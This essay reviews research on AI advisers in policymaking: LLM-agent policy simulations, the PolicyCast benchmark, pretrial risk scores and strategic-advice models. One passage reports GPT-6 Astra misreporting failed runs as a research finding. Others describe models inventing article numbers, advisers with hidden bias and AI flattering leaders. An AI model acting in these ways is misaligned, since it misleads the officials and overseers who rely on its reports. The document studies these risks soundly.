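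In their second argument, they define power as the ability to change one's environment, and attribute human power to tools and accumulated knowledge more than to brains. Barak and Edelman make a similar point about Newton, who was probably no cleverer than Archimedes but lived after many more discoveries. Patel (2026), in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, shows how easily the two are confused. If intelligence means being able to achieve one's goals in many areas, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. That meaning makes the step from intelligence to power true by definition, and doesn't help us judge whether a system that is brilliant at mathematics could get a bill through the Senate.

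*AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that powerful people do seek out intelligence by hiring physicists and other experts, and that AI could also hire people. It objects to Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI will not become more intelligent than people who use AI, because this credits the people with every improvement in the machine. In chess, a person using a program stopped having an advantage over the program alone once the program no longer needed a human partner. The paper accepts that institutions may adopt AI slowly, but treats this as a fact about institutions that is weak evidence of where things will stand in 50 years.

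Narayanan and Kapoor also made two testable predictions. They expected that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction may prove wrong. The reply cites the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that language models had passed the median member of the public, and its projection that they would match the best human forecasters by mid-2027. But matching the best individuals would not mean clearly beating a team with simple software.

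The evidence on persuasion is weaker, because most experiments test whether people will change an opinion or give up a small sum. The reply also cites suicides linked to chatbots. These deaths are strong evidence that conversations with AI can contribute to terrible harm, but they do not show that a system could pick a particular official and get that person to do a specific thing.

### Strategy in a noisy world

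Barak and Edelman accept that AI will surpass people in many fields, including software engineering and marketing, but doubt that it will gain much advantage in long-range strategy. In weather forecasting, elaborate models beat simple rules by a wide margin for the next few days, but their advantage shrinks further ahead because chance dominates. They expect politics and business to follow the same pattern.

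Some invented numbers show why. Suppose a forecast's squared error is the sum of chance, which nobody can predict, and the forecaster's mistakes. For a forecast of next week, chance contributes 1, a human's mistakes add 4 and an AI's add 1. The AI's total is 2, which is 60% lower than the human's 5. For a forecast ten years ahead, chance contributes 96, so with the same mistakes the AI's total is 97, only 3% lower than the human's 100.

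Barak and Edelman therefore compare a company that has a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers with one that AI runs entirely. In the first, the AI must explain how a decision would improve something measurable, such as market share. In the second, the strategy may have no short explanation and may succeed only if the company follows it blindly to the end. They see little evidence that such strategies work outside games, and doubt that a board would trust one. In response to Yudkowsky's chess example, they argue that checking an idea is often far easier than finding it, which is why undergraduates can learn quantum mechanics. People may likewise be able to follow an AI's reasons even when they could never have thought of them.

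Barak and Edelman take their evidence about human leaders from the test scores of Swedish men entering the army. Those who later ran companies with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, and mayors about 0.6. Doctors had scored about 1.2 above average, yet earned a third as much as the executives. Barak and Edelman argue that if quick thinking were the key to leadership, leaders should come from the top 0.1%. However, companies also choose executives for their experience, connections and manner, and the data cover only the human range, so they provide little evidence about a system that could read every document a government holds.

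Long-term strategy is also hard to train, because a system that learns by trial and error needs some attempts to succeed. If each step has a 10% chance of failure, a ten-step plan succeeds 35% of the time, but a hundred-step plan succeeds about once in 38,000 attempts. A chess program can play millions of games to get enough successes, but nobody can rerun a decade of Swedish politics. Barak and Edelman wrote when GPT-3 was a leading language model. AI systems have since learned to complete much longer tasks, so this obstacle has proved less severe than it looked, although a day-long task is still very different from a ten-year strategy.

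A strategist may not need to see ten years ahead, though. Lenin did not predict when his opportunity would come, but he was ready to use it. An AI that noticed opportunities sooner and prepared for more of them could do well in a world it could not forecast. Small advantages also add up over many decisions, as they do for a casino, but much more slowly for a government that reforms its health system once in a generation.

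### What each side expects as AI improves

If Bostrom is right, the gap between advice and outcomes should close as AI becomes more capable, possibly quite suddenly. AI would help with the later steps as well as the early ones, including winning over opponents and designing bargains nobody had thought of. Barak and Edelman would instead expect uneven change, in which AI dominated engineering and short-range forecasting but leaders with good AI advisers could still compete with any AI system pursuing its own plans.

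Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to advance far faster than its effects, and much human work to consist of controlling AI. They think this would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because the main limits on its power lie outside the technology. They admit that their thesis might be wrong, and that self-improvement would make this more likely. They also say that the limits *should* lie outside the technology, so their account is partly a recommendation. Laws and professional rules restrain AI only while people follow them, and Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken them. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether institutions will keep restricting AI when doing so puts them at a disadvantage.

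A ministry could test whether its staff depend on an AI system by switching it off for a month. This would reveal more than counting how often officials follow its advice, since they might do so because they are persuaded by it, trust the system or depend on it. If the staff could still do the work but preferred to use the system, they would trust it but not yet depend on it. If benefits went unpaid and nobody could say what the rules were, the minister would already have little practical ability to reject the system's advice, despite having the right to do so.

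## Are simulated policy results good enough to act on?

The four views mostly assume that the advice was good. But if an AI system's forecast of a policy's effects is little better than a guess, a minister makes no mistake by ignoring it, and the gap between advice and outcomes needs no further explanation. Some ignored advice was good, such as the Treasury's forecast that the Reagan tax cuts would lose revenue. However, the Treasury's model mainly applied written tax rules to real tax returns, while newer simulations attempt the much harder task of predicting what people will think and do.

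### How a simulation with language-model agents works

Researchers simulated crowds long before they had language models. In an agent-based model, they create many artificial people or vehicles, give each a few simple rules and let them interact. *Modeling Through* (Calo, 2022) gives the example of traffic, where all the drivers follow the same basic rules but it is hard to guess when a jam will form or clear. Urban planners already use such models to time traffic lights and set parking fees.

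Rules for a parent who is deciding whether to protest against a school timetable are much harder to write, so some researchers now use a language model instead. Suppose Boston had wanted to simulate reactions to its 7:15 starts. Researchers might write profiles of 1,000 residents, such as a nurse on night shifts with two young children, in proportions that match the city's population. They would give the language model one profile at a time, describe the new timetable, ask how this person would respond, and then count the answers. If 310 of the 1,000 agents would sign a petition against the timetable, the simulation's estimate is 31%. In more elaborate versions, the agents exchange messages for several rounds before the count, so that opposition can spread.

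The 1,000 agents are usually one language model answering 1,000 times. If it exaggerates how much parents mind early mornings, it will probably do so for most of the profiles, and adding more agents will not cancel the mistake. Going from 1,000 agents to 100,000 reduces the usual margin of sampling error from about three percentage points to 0.3, but neither margin accounts for a shared mistake.

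### Why it is hard to check a forecast

A government that compares four school timetables can adopt only one, so nobody observes what the other three would have done. Boston adopted none of them, so nobody will learn how much longer its teenagers would have slept. *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy* explains that this rules out the usual way of testing a predictive program, which is to compare its answers with known outcomes, as weather forecasters can do the next day. Without some other test, a simulation could be no better than a "Magic 8 Ball", a toy that gives random answers to questions.

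Randomised trials help because the group without the policy shows roughly what would have happened otherwise, but the government has to try the policy on some people first. Many researchers have relied on much weaker evidence. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (Le, Bui and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 35 studies of simulated agents, 15 of which relied entirely on whether the results seemed plausible.

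People also change their behaviour when a policy changes, so a pattern in old data may disappear as soon as a government relies on it. The economist Robert Lucas made this objection to economic models in 1976, and it is now called the Lucas critique. In a hypothetical country, 1,000 people lose their jobs each month and can claim a benefit of $1,000 a month. In past records, they claim it for four months on average, so each month's group costs $4 million. If the government raises the benefit to $1,500, a model that assumes people will still claim for four months forecasts a cost of $6 million. But if the extra money lets people wait for a better job, and the average claim lengthens to five months, the real cost is $7.5 million, which is $1.5 million more than the model forecast even though it fitted the past data perfectly.

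Simulated people may not avoid this problem. Their builders can tell each agent about the higher benefit and ask how long it would wait, but the language model learned from text that people wrote under earlier rules, so its answer may only repeat what people usually say about benefits. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) proposes testing this by changing one incentive, such as a tax or a penalty, keeping everything else the same, and comparing the simulated effect with the effect that an experiment found in real people. If the real effect was 0.30 standard deviations and the researchers had allowed a margin of 0.10, the simulated effect would have to fall between 0.20 and 0.40. It would also have to be in the right direction every time they reran the simulation or reworded the instructions. A system that failed could still be used to think up scenarios, but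 not to make forecasts.

Passing would show that the agents can respond correctly to some changes in incentives. It would be weaker evidence about policies that no government has tried, where simulations would be most useful.

Publishing a forecast can also make it wrong. Suppose 80% of a town's drivers would use a tunnel on Monday if nobody forecast the traffic. Once a forecast is published, some drivers avoid the tunnel, and the share who use it is 90% minus half the forecast. A forecast of 80% therefore brings the share down to 50%, and the forecaster seems to have been badly wrong. A forecast of 60% would come true, but to find that number the forecaster has to know how drivers react to forecasts.

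Other forecasts cause the outcomes they predict. In *Public policymaking*, MacQuillan describes how an algorithm that labels a family as "troubled" can set off a cycle of dealings between the family and social services that makes the label come true. MacQuillan, who wants governments to rely less on computing, gives no figures for how often this happens. Checking the algorithm against later records would not reveal the problem, because its prediction would appear correct.

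### One model against many simulated actors

Le and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by testing models on real decisions. Their dataset, PolicyCast, contains 1,260 AI policies from around the world and 711 analyses by law firms, think tanks, news outlets and others. They gave language models evidence dated before each decision and asked whether the policy would pass, which kinds of organisation it would affect, and whether each would gain or lose.

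They scored the last question from 0 to 1, giving gains and losses equal weight. This matters because one answer was much more common than the other. In one test, a program that always gave the more common answer would have been right 62% of the time but scored 0.38.

The main comparison covered 153 policies from 2024 onwards and 34 roles, such as chipmakers and leading AI laboratories. In one design, the model judged all 34 roles together in a single request. In another, a separate agent played each role without seeing the others' answers. The single request scored 0.07 to 0.12 higher with all three models tested. Letting the agents read one another's answers and revise their own changed the score by 0.02 at most. Le and colleagues think the single request did better because the model could compare all the parties at once, making it easier to notice, for instance, that a chipmaker's loss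 may be a competitor's gain.

Detailed profiles did not reliably help either, although simulations usually depend on them. When the researchers added descriptions of each party's activities and interests, the score of one model, DeepSeek-V3, fell from 0.61 to 0.45. Adding sixteen examples of earlier policies, labelled with their effects, raised scores in eight of nine settings. Training on past cases worked better still. In a test with 12 broader categories, a small model the researchers trained this way scored 0.85, at least 0.17 higher than much larger models without this training.

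Conversation between the agents produced no consistent improvement. In one experiment, the researchers replayed the decisions on 121 proposals that simulated organisations had accepted from one another. The recipient took the proposed action 5.8% of the time without a proposal, 35.5% with the other side's full argument, and 40.5% when the researchers merely mentioned the action as an available option. The difference between the last two figures could be due to chance. Most of the effect came from hearing that the option existed, although anyone reading the original conversations would have thought the arguments had persuaded the recipients.

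The instructions given to agents could also determine the result. In a simulation of American controls on chip exports, none of the 77 coalitions included both American and Chinese organisations. After the researchers asked agents to include a partner from the opposing bloc, 37 of 72 coalitions did. An official who saw only one of these runs could easily mistake its coalitions for a forecast.

The researchers tested predictions of whether a bill would pass on 99 bills whose outcomes were known. They scored each method by averaging its accuracy on bills that passed and its accuracy on bills that failed, so guessing would score 0.50. A rule based only on whether a bill was before the United States Congress scored 0.86. A language model given the bill's text scored 0.80, and one also given a record of earlier events scored 0.89. A setup that combined several agents scored 0.96, but it used models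 trained after 64% of the bills had been decided, so their training data may have included some of the results.

Except for whether a policy passed, the right answers in these tests were judgements. For the 34 roles, Claude Sonnet 4.5 extracted the answers from the published analyses, so a high score means the model agreed with commentators, who may have been wrong about who would gain. The three models in the main comparison, GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen2.5-72B, are several generations old, and today's models might be much better at playing separate roles. Still, the highest score in that comparison, 0.77, came from GPT-3.5, which is unlikely to have remembered the answers because its training data ended in 2021 and the policies date from 2024 onwards. The comparison involved organisations, and a large sample of ordinary residents might be easier or harder to simulate.

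### Convincing reasons and unfinished research

Advisers also have to explain laws. In *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, Lucau and Voicu (2026) gave six language models descriptions of 15 Romanian law proposals and asked them to write the official explanatory memorandum for each. Another language model then scored the results against the real memoranda on a scale of 1 to 5. Claude Haiku 4.5 and two versions of GPT-5 averaged about 4.6 for overall closeness, while three of Meta's Llama models averaged between 3.75 and 4.0.

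Despite their high average scores, the models did not do well on every kind of proposal. They did well on standard legislation, such as laws that put European Union directives into effect, but for proposals that arose from particular political circumstances, they gave plausible reasons with no basis in fact. Claude Haiku was good at finding the right kinds of argument but sometimes supported them with invented article numbers and wrong dates. Legislators would therefore get the least reliable help on unusual proposals, where they might most want outside advice.

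Fifteen proposals are a small sample, and the test measured how well a model reproduced the reasons in official memoranda, which is narrower than giving good advice. A memorandum gives the reasons that a law's sponsors want people to read, so a model could reproduce them perfectly even if the law would achieve nothing its sponsors promise.

In October 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested six newer models on 11 realistic tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that the two best models met 65% of the requirements that Epoch sets for its employees. They stress that this still counts as failure, because a manager would reject the work or send it back for revision. The models were better at clearly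 defined jobs, such as coding and data analysis, than at jobs that needed judgement.

Mistaking failed runs for findings would be particularly dangerous in policy analysis. GPT-6 Astra made this mistake in a small experiment on other AI models. It limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about what the models could do. A policy simulation could go wrong in the same way if a third of the agents gave no usable answer and the AI analyst reported that a third of the public was undecided.

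Epoch tested newer versions in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met the standard for employees, including the two at the top of Epoch's own index of AI capabilities. The standard is attainable, though. By October, Epoch had dropped one task, making basic charts, because a model could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt.

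### What a model leaves out

Even with perfect forecasts, a government would still have choices to make, and using a model can make those choices harder to see. Calo starts from a 1959 article by the political economist Charles Lindblom, who argued that officials lack the knowledge to design the best policy from scratch. Instead, they "muddle through" by setting a limited goal and correcting the unintended effects one at a time.

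Calo thinks the public may stop accepting governments that wait for a policy to cause harm before correcting it. Such a government is experimenting on its citizens, whereas engineers would model a spacecraft before launching it. American law already requires federal agencies to assess how certain actions will affect the environment and privacy, and the White House expects a cost-benefit analysis for most major rules. When Calo wrote, agencies seemed to use nothing more advanced than a spreadsheet for this work. If a simulation can anticipate harm better, an agency that refuses to use one will find it hard to argue that it has assessed the harm properly. But this argument depends on the simulation being better, which nobody has yet shown for most language-model simulations.

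Calo also warns that a model's builders have to decide what to include and what to aim for, often before anyone else is involved. His example is the video game *SimCity*, which inspired a generation of city planners. Its designer, Will Wright, borrowed its principles from *Urban Dynamics*, a book by the engineer Jay Forrester, who believed that government help for the poor would backfire. Readers of the book could see this opinion and argue with it, while players just found that their cities did better when they attracted businesses and professionals.

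Some effects can't sensibly be given a number. The US Justice Department once tried to compare the costs and benefits of making bathrooms accessible to people in wheelchairs. It could estimate the cost of the building work, but the benefit was sparing people the indignity of asking for help to use the toilet. The law professor Lisa Heinzerling, whom Calo cites, objected that to ask people what they would pay for dignity is to misunderstand what dignity is. But leaving dignity out of the calculation would, in effect, value it at zero.

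The weights given to different criteria can also decide which option ranks first. In *Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions*, Barnett and colleagues score packages of measures against AI harms by adding the expected reduction in harm to the public's rating and subtracting the cost, with a user-set weight for each. They had 31 possible measures against political manipulation, which can form more than two billion packages, so a program searches for promising ones.

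Three of their measures show the effect of the weights. The ratings and costs below are theirs, but the two cost weights are illustrative, and the example leaves out the reduction in harm. The public's rating combines how urgent people thought a measure was with how much they agreed with it. Cost runs from 1 (low) to 3 (high).

| Measure | Public rating | Cost | Rating minus cost | Rating minus three times the cost |
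|---|---|---|---|---|
| News publishers disclose their use of AI | 19.74 | 1 | 18.74 | 16.74 |
| Schools teach more digital literacy | 18.04 | 3 | 15.04 | 9.04 |
| Social media companies give users more control over their feeds | 14.66 | 1.75 | 12.91 | 9.41 |

A government with time for two measures would choose disclosure by publishers whether it gave cost a weight of one or three. Its second choice would be the schools at a weight of one and the social media companies at a weight of three. The order changes at a weight of about 2.7. If a finance minister counted only public spending, the companies' cost would be zero and the order would change at about 1.1. Data cannot show which weight is right, and the minister might never learn that somebody had chosen one.

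### Three conditions for using a simulation

In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado argue that governments should meet three conditions before a simulation informs an important decision. They worry about accurate simulations as well as bad ones. A model of how immigrants respond to support programmes could help a government design better services, but a hostile government could use it to deport more people.

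One condition for acting on simulated results is that nobody treats a simulation of a marginalised group as a neutral technical result. Data about such a group often come from earlier discrimination, so a model can match the records closely and still be misleading. The builders should check the results against what members of the group say about their own lives, and state which differences within the group the model cannot capture. If they can't do this, they should leave the group out and say so prominently. Otherwise a provisional figure may enter the official record and become the baseline for later models.

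They also oppose simulating people without their participation. Residents should help choose the scenarios and the outcomes to measure before anyone builds the model, and be able to contest how officials interpret it. Asking residents to comment on the finished results would not be enough.

Finally, somebody has to be accountable. The public record should show who commissioned the simulation, chose the scenarios and checked the results. Otherwise, the developer, the agency and the minister can each blame one of the others. The body that pays for a simulation should not control the checking, and people harmed by the decision need a formal way to challenge it.

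A simulation could meet all these conditions and still be wrong, because the conditions are mostly about fairness and responsibility. Independent checking would improve accuracy the most. Participation should help too, since Boston's parents could have quickly told the district how a 7:15 start would affect their mornings. But people often misjudge how they will behave, so Luo and colleagues go too far in counting every disagreement between a model and a community's reports as a failure of the model.

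### Better than what?

Supporters of simulations can reply that governments already act on unchecked forecasts. Lucau and Voicu argue similarly that no source of advice is perfect, and that AI advisers should be judged by whether they leave legislators better or worse informed. Human experts can be very poor forecasters. When academics and nudge specialists predicted how much more often American cities would keep changes to existing letters than keep new letters, they were out by 44 percentage points. Barnett and colleagues cite evidence that language models sometimes predict the effects of experiments better than human forecasters.

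A simulation can be useful even if its forecasts are only slightly better than officials', or slightly worse. Suppose officials' forecasts of how many people will use a new service are typically wrong by 10 percentage points, and a simulation's by 8. If the errors are independent and neither set of forecasts tends to be too high or too low, the average of the two will typically be wrong by 6.4 points. But if both are based on the same studies, their errors will tend to be similar. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the average would typically be wrong by about 8.5 points, and the government would do better to use the simulation alone.

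This reply is a good reason not to demand perfection, but it depends on a measurement of the simulation's error, which few builders can supply. The comparison should also include very simple rules. In the PolicyCast test, an official who asked only whether a bill was before Congress would have done better than a language model that had read the whole text. If many governments bought the same simulation, they could all make the same mistake in the same year, which is less likely when each relies on its own staff.

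A forecast also needs to be more accurate when the decision is harder for a government to reverse. A city that sends a badly worded reminder can change it the next year, so even a small improvement over guesswork is worth using. New start times for 105 schools are much harder to undo once families have changed their jobs and childcare. Still, even a simulation that got the number of protesting parents wrong could have helped Boston if one simulated parent had complained about the 7:15 start early enough for the district to ask real parents about it.

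## Do decision-makers give AI advice the right weight?

A forecast accurate enough to help can still do harm if the person using it trusts it too much or too little. Suppose again that an official's forecasts of the share of people who will use a new service are typically wrong by 10 percentage points. The official expects 40%, an AI system forecasts 70%, and the official settles on 50%, a third of the way towards the AI's forecast. Psychologists call that fraction the weight on advice. If the two forecasters' errors are independent and neither tends to forecast too high or too low, the best weight on the AI's forecast is *h*²/(*h*² + *a*²), where *h* is the human's typical error and *a* is the AI's.

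| AI's typical error | Best weight on the AI | Combined error at the best weight | Combined error at a weight of one third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.61 | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| 30 | 0.10 | 9.5 | 12.0 |

The Brazilian mayors moved roughly a third of the way towards the results of foreign evaluations. An official who always moves that far loses surprisingly little accuracy if the adviser is good, but would do better to ignore the advice altogether if the adviser is bad. The right amount of trust therefore depends on the adviser's quality, which people often misjudge.

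### Rejecting algorithms and preferring them

*Algorithm Aversion*, a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, tested how people react to an algorithm's mistakes. In most of the experiments, participants predicted how well business school applicants would do as students. Some first saw a statistical model's forecasts and how accurate they were. All then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's forecasts or a person's. Those who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human forecaster. People seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more readily than a machine's. In later experiments, the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

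*Algorithm Appreciation*, published in 2019 by Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore, seemed to find the opposite. Participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise their estimate. Everyone got the same advice, but some were told it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. In the photograph experiment, the first group moved about 45% of the way towards the advice and the second group moved 30%.

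The two results are compatible, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm fail. Their preference for the algorithm also weakened when they had to choose between its estimate and their own, which is the choice a minister usually faces. Logg and her colleagues also tested US national security professionals who regularly made forecasts. These professionals gave the algorithm less weight than ordinary participants did, and their accuracy suffered.

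Some officials trust algorithms too much. Green describes American police who relied on clearly wrong facial recognition matches to arrest Black men with no connection to the crime. One man spent ten days in jail, and prosecutors took almost a year to drop the charges. The usual remedy is to show users an explanation of the algorithm's advice, but Green argues that explanations make people trust the tool more in general, so they also accept more of its wrong advice.

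Police looking for a suspect have an obvious reason to welcome a match, and that may influence them more than their general attitude to machines. A 2023 Dutch study by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc compared how people responded to the same advice from an algorithm and from a human expert. Neither members of the public nor civil servants followed the algorithm more readily than the expert. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal over an algorithm that had helped tax officials wrongly accuse parents of benefit fraud, so they may have been unusually wary.

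### Risk scores in court

Courts provide the best evidence about officials, because judges have received algorithmic advice for years and researchers can follow what happened next. After an arrest, an American judge often must decide whether the person can go home on a promise to return for trial or must first deposit money, known as cash bail. Many courts give the judge a score that predicts whether the person will miss a court date or commit a new crime if released, but the judge can overrule it.

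The scores are moderately accurate. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on AI advice to judges, cites results between 0.64 and 0.73 for six tools used before trial, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A result of 0.70 means that, given one person who went on to offend and one who did not, the tool gives the first a higher score 70% of the time.

Kleinberg and colleagues trained a more advanced algorithm in 2018 and found that judges released people with a predicted risk of 75% almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48%. In simulations, the algorithm's choices could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Both estimates assumed that the court would follow the algorithm's recommendations.

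The outcome was different in Kentucky, where judges kept the decision. The state had used some kind of algorithm in these decisions since the 1970s, and a 2011 law made its use mandatory and favoured release without payment for people with low or moderate scores. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, by the economist and law professor Megan Stevenson, uses records of more than a million criminal cases to compare decisions before and after the change. Judges changed the kind of bail they set, but the share of people released rose only slightly, and even this effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new crimes did not become less common. A comparison over time cannot fully separate the effect of the score from the effects of the law's other reforms. But the American Constitution Society's *Roadblock to Reform*, which covers research on Kentucky and Virginia,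 also reports that many judges ignored the tools' recommendations. Both states had adopted the tools to reduce the number of people in jail and prison.

*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that avoided the problem of comparing different years. Staff calculated Public Safety Assessment scores for every case, using the person's age and criminal history but not race or gender. They gave the judge a printout with the scores and a recommendation in even-numbered cases, and the judge decided without them in odd-numbered ones. A clerk assigned the case numbers in order and nobody else knew which was next, so prosecutors could not steer a case into either group. The first results covered 1,891 people.

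| | Judge without the score (943 cases) | Judge with the score (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Release on a signed promise, no cash | 74.8% | 74.4% |
| Person missed a court date | 29.3% | 29.7% |
| Person committed a new offence | 28.0% | 27.3% |

The differences are tiny. With groups of this size, the margin of error for new offences is about four percentage points either way, so the trial rules out a large improvement but could have missed a modest one.

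Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (*Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, 2025) analysed a slightly updated version of the same data and found that seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it 5.6 percentage points more often. The judge still went against it in about 30% of cases. The extra agreement did not make the decisions more accurate.

The judge's resistance to the tool's advice seems reasonable, because Ben-Michael and colleagues found that following the recommendation every time would have been worse. It would have imposed cash bail on more people who would not have offended if released. The researchers could not observe what people in jail would have done outside, so they calculated the best and worst possible cases. They found that the judge alone did better than the tool alone if an unnecessary demand for cash is considered at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing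 someone who then offends. At lower ratios, the results were inconclusive. Llama 3, an older language model, also made less accurate decisions than the judge, although this is weak evidence about current models.

The judge had information that the formula left out, such as a police officer's sworn statement describing the arrest and sometimes a defence lawyer's account of whether the person had a job or family nearby. Such information helps only some judges. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges, some of whom improved on the algorithm by overruling it. The better judges were more cautious about violent charges and aggravating circumstances. The worse ones tended to jail people with an address in another state, although having such an address did little to predict misconduct.

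The newest trial took place in four Utah counties, where judges make the first decision from a file, without a hearing. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analyses 9,855 cases in which chance decided whether the judge saw the tool's assessment. Judges demanded cash where the tool would have recommended release in 52.7% of all cases when they did not see the assessment, and in 46.1% when they did. Among only the cases where the tool recommended release, the rates were about 80% and 72%. The advice clearly had an effect, but judges still rejected recommendations to release far more often than they followed them.

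In Wisconsin the tool was harsher than the judge, while in Utah it was more lenient than the judges. The judges who rejected its advice therefore can't all have been unusually harsh, or all unusually lenient. They may have wanted information the score doesn't contain. Imai and colleagues point out that a risk score predicts what will happen if the judge releases someone, but not whether cash bail would change it. Suppose two people each have a 40% risk of committing a crime if released. Cash bail would reduce one person's risk to 10% and leave the other's at 40%, perhaps because that person would quickly find the money. Both have the same score, but bail would help only with the first. Bail can even make matters worse for some people. Whether Utah's judges made better decisions with the tool depends on how much one objects to requiring cash bail from people who could have been released without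 it, and the more one objects, the better the decisions with the tool look.

Judges also use risk scores for more than prediction. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large American criminal courts and found that they used scores strategically to handle competing pressures. For example, a low score might help a judge defend an unpopular release. In Kentucky, changing the recommendation but not the predictions changed bail decisions, which should not have happened if judges had wanted only the forecast.

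Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk scores have had "at most modest effects" on pretrial and sentencing decisions. They find little sign that judges rely on the scores too much, and in Virginia the recommendations lost influence over time. In Wisconsin, judges' distrust was at least partly reasonable, since the tool was no better than the person using it. Most of this research concerns a few simple American tools, and a judge might treat a persuasive written recommendation from a language model quite differently.

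### When distrust is rational

Even an adviser who knows everything may deserve distrust if they want a different decision from the one the decision-maker would want. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such an adviser can communicate.

Suppose a minister has to decide what share of a budget to spend on flood defences. The minister's ideal share is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. An AI adviser has the exact figure, but its supplier also builds flood walls and has set the adviser up to aim for a share higher by an amount *b*. Each side's loss grows with the square of the distance between the decision and its own target. The minister knows *b* but cannot check the advice.

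If *b* is 0.1 and the right share is 0.50, the adviser wants 0.60. The adviser would report 0.60 to a minister who believed every report, so the minister subtracts 0.1. The adviser then has a reason to report 0.70, and the minister has a reason to subtract more, so exact figures cannot be credible. A vague message can be credible, because exaggerating from "low" to "high" would move the decision further than the adviser wants.

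With two messages, the minister responds to each by choosing the middle of the range it covers. If the dividing line is *t*, "low" leads to a share of *t*/2 and "high" to (1 + *t*)/2. For both messages to be credible, an adviser exactly at the line must be indifferent between the two results, so its own target, *t* + *b*, must lie halfway between them:

*t* + *b* = (1 + 2*t*)/4, which gives *t* = 1/2 − 2*b*.

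At *b* = 0.1 the line between "low" and "high" is at 0.3, and the minister spends 0.15 after "low" and 0.65 after "high". When the right share is 0.29, the adviser's target is 0.39, which is slightly closer to 0.15, so it honestly reports "low". When the right share is 0.31, its target is 0.41, which is slightly closer to 0.65, so it reports "high". Three messages cannot work at this value of *b*. At *b* = 0.25 the line reaches zero, and the adviser can convey nothing.

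| Difference in aims (*b*) | Most messages that can be credible | Minister's typical error with advice | Typical error if the adviser decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.25 |

The whole loss in the third column comes from the difference between the AI's aims and the minister's, because the AI already has the exact answer. A government that finds its AI adviser untrustworthy for this reason gains nothing by buying a better forecaster from the same supplier.

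The last column shows that in every row the minister would make smaller errors by handing over the decision than by asking for advice, a surprising result that the economist Wouter Dessein examined in 2002. An adviser with full control has no reason to hide anything and would simply spend *b* too much. Handing over the decision works only if the minister knows that the difference in aims is small. If nobody can measure an AI system's aims, the minister could be giving the budget to a system that would spend all of it on walls. Smaller errors also wouldn't settle who has the right to decide.

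The result changes when evidence can be checked. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied sellers who could hide evidence but not forge it. In the flood example, suppose the minister knows that the adviser has a genuine survey, and will conclude that the right share is zero if the adviser refuses to show it. The adviser always wants more than zero, so it does best to show the survey, and the minister learns the exact figure. A government can get some of this benefit by demanding data and code that its own staff can rerun. The argument fails if the minister cannot tell whether a survey exists, or if nobody in the ministry can understand it.

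Consulting rival advisers can help too. Vijay Krishna and John Morgan showed in 2001 that a decision-maker gains from consulting two experts when one wants a higher figure than the decision-maker does and the other wants a lower one. If both want a higher figure, consulting them together adds nothing to what the less biased one would convey alone. A minister worried about the wall builder's AI should therefore consult one set up by people who want to spend less on walls. A second AI from another wall builder would not help, even if it were a different model. The rival figures that American agencies and congressional committees produced about food stamps came closer to advice from opposing sides.

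Crawford and Sobel's model fits the court scores poorly because the Public Safety Assessment applies the same formula to everyone and cannot adjust a score strategically. A judge who dislikes its recommendations can therefore still learn from its predictions. A language model writes a new answer each time, and its training or instructions may favour a particular result without the user knowing. The minister in Crawford and Sobel's model knows the adviser's bias, *b*. Someone who does not know the direction of an adviser's bias cannot correct for it, and may be wise to give even accurate advice little weight.

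### Flattery

An AI adviser may also lean towards what its user already thinks. Yarhi-Milo (2026), in *What Happens When AI Is the President’s Advisor?*, warns that AI could return leaders' own assumptions to them "with the authority of objective analysis". Such advice would be dangerous because it would look like independent confirmation. A president who is 60% sure that a rival will back down has good reason to become more confident if a system that supposedly reached its conclusion separately agrees. But if the system was only repeating the president's opinion, its agreement should not have changed the president's confidence. The worry has some basis, since AlgorithmWatch found in small tests that a chatbot's account of the evidence could reverse depending on the politician's party.

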